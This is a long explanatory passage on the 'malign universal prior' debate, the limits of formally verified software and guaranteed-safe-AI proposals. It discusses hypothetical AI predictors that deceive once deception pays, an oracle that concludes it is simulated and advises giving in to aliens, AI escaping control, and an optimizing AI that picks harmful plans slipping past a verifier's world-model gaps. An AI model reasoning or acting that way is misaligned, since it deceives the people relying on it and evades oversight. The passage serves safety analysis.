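A bad choice of universal machine can ruin AIXI as an agent but does only limited harm to a predictor, so prediction has so far looked like the safe part of Hutter's theory. In 2016, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the reflective oracle, argued in a blog post that the universal prior, which favours hypotheses with shorter programs, is dangerous even when used only for prediction. He thinks that some of the shortest programs that fit our observations contain intelligent beings, who would choose the programs' predictions to manipulate us. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign".

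Nobody has turned the argument into a theorem. The debate has taken place mainly on the forum LessWrong, where an index page, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts that restate, defend or attack the argument, including ones by Charlie Steiner (2022) and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024).

### Universes inside programs

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, first shows that the shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. The example is a version of Python in which you must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so you can type each letter of "exec" ten times, put the ordinary program in quotation marks, and use only 66 characters. For long programs, this method can save almost 90% of the characters. Nearly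 every shortest program in the new language is therefore an ordinary Python program inside an exec command, and any safety feature added by the new language would not apply to it.

Simulated universes might offer a similar detour. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the camera's output. Call this the plain hypothesis. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and copied the camera's output to a place that the program reads. Christiano's argument that the second program may have more weight runs as follows:

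1. The prior depends on a program's length and not on its running time. A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws and run it for as long as life takes to evolve.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings spread until they control much of what happens.
3. They discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe contributes to the universal prior. One hypothesis in the prior runs their universe and reads bits from a particular place, so whoever controls that place controls what the hypothesis predicts.
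4. They look for other worlds in which someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person will have.
5. They write this data in the places that a short program is most likely to read. A program that reads one of these places then fits the person's observations perfectly.
6. When the decision comes, they write whatever serves their own aims. If the person wants to know which computer program to run next, for example, they might supply one that works for them.

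The reward-seeking hypotheses that Cohen and colleagues studied were longer than hypotheses that only predict well, because they needed a few extra bits to specify when to switch to deception. Xu argues that Christiano's program doesn't need this extra length because it contains no instruction to deceive. It specifies a universe and a place to read, and the inhabitants of that universe choose to be accurate until inaccuracy serves their interests better.

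### Counting the bits

Both hypotheses have to specify a universe and where the right data is in it. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Plain hypothesis | Simulators | Simulators in a costlier universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify the universe | 400 | 400 | 460 |
| Bits to find the observer's data | 300 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 650 | 710 |

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. In the second column, the simulators' program is 50 bits shorter than the plain hypothesis, so the odds in their favour are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. In the third column, their universe takes 60 more bits to describe, which is less than eight letters of ordinary text, and the odds favour the plain hypothesis by 2¹⁰ to 1, or about a thousand to one.

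A defender of the argument must therefore explain why simulators could pick out the observer with fewer bits than the plain hypothesis needs. The plain hypothesis has to pick out one camera from everything in our universe, including the insides of stars. The simulators ignore nearly all of this, because they copy only data that somebody will use with the universal prior to make an important decision. They can also concentrate on people whose universal machine happens to have a short program for the simulators' own universe. Xu guesses that people use such a machine in between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Considering only those universes would save the simulators 20 to 30 bits, and considering only important decisions would save another 10. Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update.

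Xu also tries to estimate how many bytes it would take to specify the simulators' universe. He uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in the most favourable programming language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way to read the output, and suggests a total of perhaps 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

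This comparison is weaker than it appears because the simulators' program has to reproduce the same million bytes as the plain hypothesis. Specifying a simple universe takes up only part of its length. The 8-byte figure is also a guess, since nobody has found a small pattern in the Game of Life that evolves intelligence.

### Could the simulators know what to write?

The universal prior certainly contains malign hypotheses in one sense, because it covers every program, including one that prints the data so far followed by false predictions. Christiano's argument depends on the stronger claim that beings inside a short program could work out what to print.

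nostalgebraist doubts that they could. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, simulators who live inside a program can't calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute. But a substitute that gives answers in a reasonable time has to favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe is extremely slow. The simulators would then have influence over the true prior without being able to predict its users, while having almost no influence over the substitute, whose users they could predict.

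Steiner had already suggested a way around part of this problem. The simulators could look for universes where somebody has a device that computes the prior, and run each one until just before that person first uses it. They would then know what data the person was about to enter, without having to calculate the device's answer. To run a universe past that point, they could try every possible answer, which would add one bit to their program for each bit of the answer. The plain hypothesis would need those extra bits too, because no short program can generally predict the device's answers.

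Another reader replied to nostalgebraist that rough reasoning might be enough. For example, an expert who is one of ten government advisers can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without simulating the government. nostalgebraist answered that small approximations sometimes change the result completely. A theory that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane wing, for instance, gets the forces on the whole wing wrong, and a prior that contains simulators reasoning about that same prior might be just as sensitive to approximation. Neither side worked out a case in enough detail to show which comparison is better.

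Another critic objected that the simulators can't see the output of the program that contains them. For every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short program prints 0 instead. The simulators have no evidence about which one they are in, or whether it reads that cell at all. Christiano replied that they don't need to know, because they can write the data in many places and many codes at once. Programs that read the wrong place or reverse the code are ruled out when their output fails to match the observations, and the few that read the data correctly remain. The plain hypothesis also needs a rule that turns events in a universe into the right bits, so only the difference in length between the two rules matters.

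The same answer applies to the objection that a simple reading rule would start long before life evolved. The plain hypothesis must also start reading at a particular late time, and Xu points out that some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

Such hypotheses are not a fault in the prior if they have little weight, because any prior that rules out no computable pattern must include some hypotheses that fit the past but predict the future wrongly. If the simulators' program were 50 bits longer than the plain hypothesis, it could change a prediction by less than one part in a quadrillion.

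### Do they outweigh the plain hypothesis?

Steiner expected to find that the simulators lose, but changed his mind after some rough calculations. Someone who lives for 80 years receives around 10¹⁶ bits of sensory data. The Earth has about 10⁵¹ electrons, so a program that listed their states would be far longer than the data it had to explain. The best plain hypothesis therefore simulates the whole universe from a simple beginning, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and then locates one observer in it. If the universe has many quantum branches, locating the observer could take a hundred million bits.

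The simulators can save most of these bits if few people use the prior. If only one person in our universe ever uses it, a program that already specifies our universe needs almost no extra bits to specify whose data to copy. If a trillion people use it, the program needs about 40 more bits, and if everyone does, the simulators have no advantage left. On this account, the first important use of the prior would be the most dangerous. Steiner was about 85% confident in his conclusions.

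Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a similar change of mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth, who analysed joint AIXI with Hutter, had assumed that the universal prior handles evidence properly and could not be misled in this way. He now thinks it goes wrong because it lacks our knowledge that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, probably a brain or a computer. Under the universal prior, the data might come from a dust cloud, so the plain hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something intelligent. The simulators' hypothesis does not need most of these bits, because the simulators evolved intelligence themselves and want to influence only decision-makers.

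He still thinks that the argument asks a lot of the simulators and their targets:

- A short program must describe the simulators' universe.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would do better to use that description to find the observer in our universe.
- Life must probably evolve quite soon, because a very late time may take many bits to specify.
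- The simulators must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other simulators who want different things.
- Our universe must be computable and preferably simple, or they would have to run far more simulations to include it.
- The user of the prior must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately.

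Xu answers some of these points. He expects one simple universe to dominate any given decision, because weight falls quickly as program length increases. Even if a hundred groups were equally strong, each could act with a probability of 1%, a penalty of fewer than 7 bits. He also thinks that simulators with enormous resources might need only a small share of them for the computation. These replies show only that the obstacles might be surmountable.

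Running more simulations doesn't overcome them either. In an exchange that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines simulators who run a trillion copies of our world and suggests that each copy has about as much weight as the original. But if there are 2⁴⁰ copies, or about a trillion, a program generally needs 40 bits to specify which one it reads. Each such program has 2⁻⁴⁰ of the weight of a program that doesn't need those bits, so all of them together have only as much weight as that one program. The simulators gain by making a copy easy to find rather than by making many copies. Wyeth likewise denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one.

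Wyeth also expects the simulators' hypothesis to lose weight over time, because it has to specify when they will interfere. They would probably choose moments with short descriptions, which become rarer over time because there are few short descriptions (only 1,023 binary descriptions are shorter than ten bits, for example). Each such moment that passes normally is evidence against interference. Wyeth admits that this could take many years, and that the fear of interference might remain strong around important decisions. Dai suggests that the simulators could keep replacing used simulations with fresh copies in which nothing has happened yet. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

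The critic who raised the problem of the invisible output also pointed out a third kind of hypothesis, a program that makes the anthropic update without any simulators. It could directly pick out data used in important decisions and then predict them honestly. The critic guessed 96 bits for the route through evolved simulators and 30 bits for the direct one. Christiano thought that defining an important decision would be much harder for a program than specifying a physical process that living things could control. The critic gave wide ranges for every figure, and neither of them could measure the lengths they disagreed about.

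Calculation is unlikely to settle the matter, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and depends on the universal machine. Xu mentions a defence that exploits this dependence, in which the user could choose the machine using detailed historical data that simulators would find hard to reproduce. The simulators could not then know which users were running a machine that favoured them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained from that knowledge. Xu notes that the defence might fail if some simulators could reproduce history easily or coordinate with one another.

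If the simulators dominate, the prior's best-known guarantee still holds but gives little protection. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves a version of it for any predictor that mixes hypotheses. If a hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ *w*, whatever the data. For a plain hypothesis of 700 bits, the extra loss is at most 700 bits.

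Suppose the simulators have odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 and confidently predict the wrong bit. The predictor then gives the right bit a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ and loses 50 bits. That refutes these simulators for good, but the bound allows up to 14 mistakes of this size, and one could be enough if somebody used the prediction to make an irreversible decision. This would be a mismatch of definition, because the definition guarantees few errors in total, while the user needs accuracy on the predictions that matter most. If the simulators don't dominate, that is only because of how many bits certain universes happen to need, not because of the theorem.

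### What a time limit changes

Christiano's simulators depend on unlimited computation that the universal prior doesn't penalize, so an obvious remedy is to penalize it. The speed prior does this by penalizing a program for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. Taking 10³⁰ times as many steps adds about 100 bits to the penalty, which would turn the simulators' hypothetical 50-bit advantage into a 50-bit disadvantage.

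An early follow-up to Christiano's post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, doubts that this is enough, because a fast program could reason in general terms about what simulators would probably want and adjust its predictions accordingly, without simulating their universe. A reader asked how such a program could know what the simulators would write without simulating them, which is nostalgebraist's question applied to a program with even less computing power.

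In a discussion under Wyeth's post, one reader proposed a strict cut-off instead, keeping only programs of *N* bits that run for at most *T* steps and giving them all equal weight. Shorter programs still count for more, because a program that needs only ℓ bits can be followed by any *N* − ℓ bits, so it accounts for a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total. This predictor is computable in principle and has a similar bound on its errors. Compared with any program that runs within the time limit, its total extra loss is at most about that program's length in bits.

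Another participant replied that the limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes a vast amount of computation to simulate. The bound would then not apply to the plain hypothesis. If the shortest good predictor within the limit took 10,000 bits instead of 700, the bound would allow 200 mistakes of 50 bits each, rather than 14. The participant also worried that the search might find a compact program that reasons intelligently about its data and has aims of its own. Such a program could be right nearly all the time and save its false predictions for when they would best serve those aims.

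The reader who proposed the cut-off answered that the error bound limits the possible harm. The other participant was not persuaded, because the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why it would rule out such programs. Someone else added that programs on a real computer can do more than print predictions and might try to interfere with the hardware.

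The critics of the time limit seem right about the bound, but they did not show that an efficient predictor would have aims of its own. A time limit probably removes simulated galaxies and their inhabitants, but it leaves the problem Cohen and colleagues described, in which a hypothesis fits all the data so far and then behaves differently.

Steiner thinks the malign prior is no great problem for AI safety, because nobody has a device that computes the prior and practical learning methods ignore programs they can't run. He also doubts that an AI could work out what the simulators want by general reasoning, because a simple universe can produce creatures with complicated desires, as ours did. Neth's point that computable approximations of the prior need not come to agree partly supports Steiner's caution, since a conclusion about the ideal prior, good or bad, does not automatically apply to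 any of them.

A reviewer of Xu's post disagrees and argues that the universal prior is only an example. In the reviewer's allegory, wizards summon a superhuman mind to save their world. The mind wonders why it is the summoned mind and not a milkmaid, and decides the best explanation is that it is in a simulation built around its own point of view. The reviewer thinks any AI could reach this conclusion if it prefers simple explanations, can estimate what sorts of simulators exist, and describes the world only through its own observations.

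### Would believing them be a mistake?

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also makes the argument without the universal prior. In his example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether humanity's president will be happier in ten years after a war with neighbouring aliens or after giving in to their demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the oracle notices that a short simulation of an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, and that someone who wanted to influence real oracles might run millions of them. It concludes that it is probably in one. It then estimates that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours and would reward the answer that favours the aliens, so it advises giving in.

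In Christiano's version, the simulators need only one copy instead of millions, as long as a short program can find it. Matolcsi considers the arguments otherwise the same and thinks the details about program length have mostly distracted people. Readers have objected to both versions that simulators could want anything, so their existence gives no reason to predict one thing over another. Wyeth answers that if one universe dominated, its inhabitants' values would determine the prediction, and that even many different simulators might push the prediction in the same direction.

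Matolcsi thinks the problem lies in the users' question rather than the oracle's reasoning, because they asked for a probability when they needed advice about what to do. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the choice matters a million times more if the war is real. Weighted by probability, the stakes are 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 in the real case and about 1 in the simulated case. The users should therefore act as if the war is real, even if they agree with the oracle's probabilities. If this is right, the universal prior could be a sound formalization of inference, and the mistake would be to treat a prediction of what the instruments will record as a proxy for what to do.

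*Some problems with making induction benign* considers building this weighting into the predictor but is pessimistic, because somebody would first have to define which parts of the universe matter. If the definition were wrong, simulators could exploit it by giving their copies control of a region that was weighted too heavily. A reader replied that an agent with the right utility function would weigh the possibilities correctly without a separate definition. But if the agent has to learn that function by predicting what people will do, simulators who control the predictions can corrupt the function.

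Some readers of Wyeth's post hoped that a better decision theory would help, because simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent that never gave in to them. Others answered that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any such policy. Malign hypotheses are among those beliefs, and nothing marks them as attacks.

Wyeth gives a reason to think that the belief is an error. He compares the inference from the prior to an argument that someone with a soul separate from the world might make: it is surprising that I am a thinking being and not a rock, so a thinking being who cares about me probably made the universe, and I should find out what he wants. The argument depends on that surprise, but nobody who already knows that all reasoning takes place in brains or machines should feel it. If the prior favors the simulators because of the bits that the plain hypothesis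 uses to specify this known fact, then it is a poor formalization of inference by anything that is part of the world. Applying its rules perfectly would still lead to a conclusion that a well-informed reasoner would not reach.

Adding the missing knowledge would not fully solve the problem. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes a predictor that considers where it is in the world. If aliens in the same universe build many computers and feed them the data that ours will receive, most of the computers with that data are theirs. The aliens would not need to simulate anything, because they could put people on real planets and arrange what happens there. The predictor might be right to think that it is probably on one of those planets. Whether it is right depends on what the aliens have actually done, which no choice of prior can settle.

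The case for believing in Christiano's simulators is weaker, because it depends on the prior's weights. Odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 are a reason for belief only if a program really is twice as likely to be true for each bit shorter it is. Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesians that reason governs how people should update their beliefs, but not which probabilities they should start from. He concludes that Solomonoff's universal prior does not escape this limit. On that view, someone who finds that the simulators dominate can keep Bayes' rule and reject the prior.

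## Verified software and proofs about the wrong model of the world

Nobody can run the predictor in Christiano's argument, so the debate about it relies on guesses. Ordinary software provides better evidence, because researchers have proved properties of programs and protocols that millions of people then used and attackers studied for years.

A proof of software correctness shows that a program meets its specification if certain assumptions hold about what the program relies on, including the processor, the network and other software. If one of those assumptions is false, the model doesn't match the world, which is the same kind of mismatch as at Thule.

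### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, to agree on a new key for the session:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now calculate the same session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, which usually comes from the Wi-Fi password.
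3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The phone acknowledges this, installs the key and starts to encrypt data with it.

Changhua He and colleagues (2005) proved this handshake secure in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. In their model, an attacker could read, block, alter and insert messages, but could not break the underlying cryptography. Under those assumptions, the session key stays secret and each side can be sure it is talking to the other.

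Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if no acknowledgement arrives. A phone that followed the standard would then reinstall the same key, which reset the counter it used to number packets.

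The reset matters because WPA2 normally encrypts each packet by XORing it with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the packet number. Sending two different packets with the same key and number is therefore like using a one-time pad twice. An attacker could cause this by blocking the acknowledgement.

None of this contradicted the 2005 theorem. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack never revealed the session key or let anyone impersonate a device during the handshake. The proof's model included neither key installation nor a packet counter, so it could not express the requirement that a device install each key only once. The packet cipher had its own security proof, which assumed that packet numbers never repeat under the same key. Both proofs were sound, but nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such repeats.

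This failure is better described as a mismatch of model than of definition. Users wanted private traffic and the theorem was about a private key, but a secret key does keep traffic private as long as devices install it only once. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped this version of the attack because they happened to ignore a repeated third message, contrary to the standard. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the key that all devices on a network share.

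Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates that stop a repeated message from resetting the counter. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger then built a far more detailed model that includes the counters and the interactions between WPA2's handshakes. It was the first model detailed enough to reveal the 2017 attacks, and they used it to prove that the patched protocol meets its goals. The missing feature could therefore be formalized, but nobody had done so before the attacks.

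### Where verified systems go wrong

WPA2 is a single case, and people remember it because it failed. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports a more systematic search for faults. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. The researchers read and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

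| Where the bugs were | Number | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the disk, network and clients | 11 | Model |
| Specifications | 3 | Definition |
| Verification tools | 2 | Check |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Some of the bugs were serious. In Verdi, a crash while a server was saving its state could destroy data that the proof assumed was safely on disk. Other bugs gave clients wrong results or undermined the verification. Most of the bugs involved a small amount of code at the boundary between verified and unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

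The table lists no protocol bugs, which is as important as the 16 bugs it does list. Programming computers to agree when they can crash or lose messages is notoriously hard, and reports on comparable unverified systems did include protocol bugs. However, the verified systems were only three research prototypes, and finding no bugs in a component does not show that it has none.

A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed randomly generated programs to 11 compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. They found more than 325 unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning, had a few in its unverified parts. After its developers fixed these, the researchers found no program that CompCert translated wrongly in about six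 years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code for some programs.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct on their own, according to kirancodes.me. A tester then used Claude to attack it. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, but the tester found two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

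Cryspen, which makes verified cryptographic software, has noticed the same pattern over a decade. Its *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes bugs that kept appearing in unverified wrappers and interface code while large verified components stayed free of them. Cryspen has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and one of its critics, Symbolic Software (2026), drew a different lesson from a bug in Cryspen's library libcrux. The bug was in an internal layer without a proof, but it corrupted the results of the library's post-quantum encryption. Symbolic Software calls the distinction between verified and unverified layers technically accurate but practically misleading, because users whose cryptography failed had no reason to care which layer was at fault.

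Both accounts can be true, because verification seems to remove most faults from the code it covers, but users depend on the whole product. Publicity often leaves unclear which parts were verified. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), a later post prompted by a bug, describes the result more narrowly, as strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

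### What seL4 leaves to the hardware

seL4 is the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can read, change and run. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years and uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also come up in testing and use. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. Others covered the compiled code on some processors, so that users there no longer have to trust the compiler.

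seL4's developers publish a list of what the proofs still take for granted. The main items are:

- The hardware works as its documentation describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A small amount of hand-written low-level code is correct, including the code that starts the machine and manages its memory caches.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, restricted or trusted.
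- For the proof of confidentiality, information leaks only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

Two discoveries about hardware revealed behavior that the proofs did not cover. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that reading one row of memory very rapidly can flip bits in the rows beside it. This effect, called Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used an ordinary program to trigger it and take control of a computer. A proof that a program never changes a certain piece of memory does not protect that memory if it can change without being written to.

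Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in January 2018, can reveal secrets without changing the contents of memory. Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the results, but running those instructions leaves traces in the cache that another program can detect by timing its own reads. Secrets can therefore leak even when the processor computes exactly what its documentation requires.

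seL4's list covered both problems years before the discoveries. Rowhammer makes the assumption about hardware false, while Spectre uses timing, which the confidentiality proof openly left out. This supports kave's defence of true names, that they reduce countless worries to a few assumptions that people can argue about. But "the hardware works as documented" is one line about billions of transistors, and reading it would not have helped anyone to predict Rowhammer.

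Systems with such gaps can still be much harder to attack than ordinary ones. In about 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA put software built with formal methods, including seL4, on a helicopter and invited expert hackers to break in. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that the hackers failed to take control of the flight system despite repeated attempts, which was unusual for experienced hackers with privileged access. The test measured what those hackers could do in the time they had, so it is evidence that the system was secure in practice, but not that every assumption behind the proofs was true.

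### Proofs for 123 libraries

Few companies can spend 20 person-years verifying a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

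The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned each test into a specification requiring that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 programs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could not replace the proofs.

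The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Because the proofs cover compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler, but most phones and servers use other kinds of processor and so run different compiled code. An application can also call a library in ways that the test program does not. A library that returns a wrong answer and exits normally still meets the specification unless the test includes an assertion that catches the error. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and that Claude patched bugs found along the way.

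The project could move quickly partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. Most requirements are specific to one program, and somebody has to write them down. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the AI to try again. If proofs became easy to produce, the difficult part would be writing the specification.

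A later experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how difficult this is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, cases where a program breaks a rule it is meant to follow. Programmers often leave such rules unwritten. When Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rules from the source code and check them with informal proofs, it found 8 of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21. Part of the improvement must come from the hint, because a list of the broken rules narrows the search. Even so, the model was evidently much better at checking a stated requirement than at inferring one.

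### The proposal to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from programs to what AI systems do in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
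- A **verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model predicts a patient's blood sugar from doses and meals. The specification requires the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in 10,000 per day, and the verifier proves that a dosing plan meets this requirement. If the world model leaves out exercise, the plan may be dangerous for a patient who goes running, even though the proof is correct. A badly chosen threshold would instead be a mismatch of definition, and a verifier that accepted a faulty proof would be a mismatch of check.

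Most criticism focuses on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has such a proof about the physical behaviour of any engineered system. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

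Predicting harm to people would be far harder. Dickson discusses a proposal to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not make anything dangerous, and argues that the proof would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body in enough detail to start the simulation. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar complaint and compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

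A reader objected that nobody needed to prove a DNA sequence harmless, which was the claim Dickson had attacked. The proposals included machines that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. This answers the point about simulation well, since a program can compare a sequence with a list without modeling the human body. But a machine that synthesized a new, unlisted pathogen would still satisfy the specification, so narrowing the claim replaces the risk of a wrong model with the risk of an incomplete definition.

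Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. His reply also bears on Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which shows that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. This suggests that no efficient method handles every case, but efficient checks may still be possible for systems designed to be checked.

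Omohundro also argued that the fundamental laws of everyday life are already known, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Two other readers debated whether this helps, using freezing water as an example. One thought that a simulation from the known laws would give the right freezing point on a large enough computer. The other replied that, in practice, physicists choose their approximations by looking at measurements, and that nobody has derived the details of freezing from the fundamental laws alone. They probably agreed, though, that a proof about a real machine needs a model people can calculate with, which the known laws do not provide by themselves.

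Another reader gave an example without any physics. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the program must never send a series of innocent-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To state this requirement exactly, the programmer would have to describe every other system the program might affect, including flaws nobody has found.

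Omohundro answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure from attack by AI. Software, cryptography and computer hardware could come with proofs that a specified class of adversaries cannot break them, and hardware controls could limit what AI systems do. When a reader suggested that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge. The long-term designs he had in mind require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

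### What the programmes have produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple led. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as governments ban the sale of drugs that lack them. He also describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a small neural network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves it correct. The network in his example adds numbers, so its specification is very easy to write.

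By mid-2025, researchers in the field were treating AI models as "untrusted generators", a phrase from the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model supplies code along with a proof that the code has some safety property, and the user's own computer checks the proof, so nobody has to prove anything about the model itself. One proposal in the newsletter applies this approach to code completions, the suggestions a model makes while someone is programming.

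AI then became much better at finding proofs. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. Start-ups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence now want to use the same methods to verify the world's software. Dickson had argued that advances in AI would not help enough until it was too late. His prediction already looks wrong for proofs about code, but his main point was about models of the world, and the projects of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid needing such a model by proving things about code. Metz notes that even with these proofs, designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people start to use a program.

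Verified code would still make AI safer in one respect, because a system that escapes human control could do less damage if it could not break into other computers. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports such work but denies that it can replace research on the AI systems themselves.

### When the verified system looks for gaps

An AI system that chooses actions to achieve a goal may effectively search for conditions that its designers forgot, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. In this it is unlike a bridge, which does not search for loads that its designers left out.

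Suppose an AI can choose between a million plans, of which 100,000 are harmful, and a verifier rejects every plan that is harmful according to its world model. If the model identifies 99.9% of the harmful plans and raises no false alarms, the verifier accepts 900,000 safe plans and 100 harmful ones. An accepted plan picked at random would be harmful about once in 9,000 attempts. But the AI picks the plan that best achieves its goal. If the most effective plans tend to be harmful, for instance because they use other people's computers without permission, the best accepted plan could easily be one of the 100. If all 100 outperform every safe plan, the AI will always choose a harmful one.

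The verifier removes every plan that is harmful according to the world model, so any harmful plan that passes depends on an error in the model. A bound on the probability of harm has the same weakness, because it is guaranteed only if the model is right, and the search selects for errors that raise a plan's score.

In the WPA2 and Rowhammer cases, human attackers also made an assumption fail more often than ordinary use would suggest. WPA2 acknowledgements get lost by accident, but an attacker could cause the loss at a chosen moment. Rowhammer relies on bit flips in memory, which are rare in normal use, but a program can be written to cause them.

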